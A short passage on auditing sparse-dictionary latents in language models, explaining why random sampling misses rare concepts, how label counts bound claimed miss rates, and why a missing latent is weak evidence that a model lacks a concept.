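Random sampling is a poor way to collect examples of a rare concept. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no tokens on which it fires, so the auditor has to search for examples deliberately or write them. Choosing passages on which the latent fires would leave out every case that the latent misses.

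The number of labels also limits what the auditor can claim. If a family misses 10 of 100 labelled cases, the true miss rate is plausibly between about 5% and 17%. If it misses none of 300, the true rate is probably below 1%, as long as the labelled cases resemble those in the audit.

Failing to find a latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, knew of London boroughs that had no latents in its largest dictionary. If a probe trained on varied, well-labelled examples also fails, the case for absence is stronger. Even then, the model may represent the concept at another layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't read.
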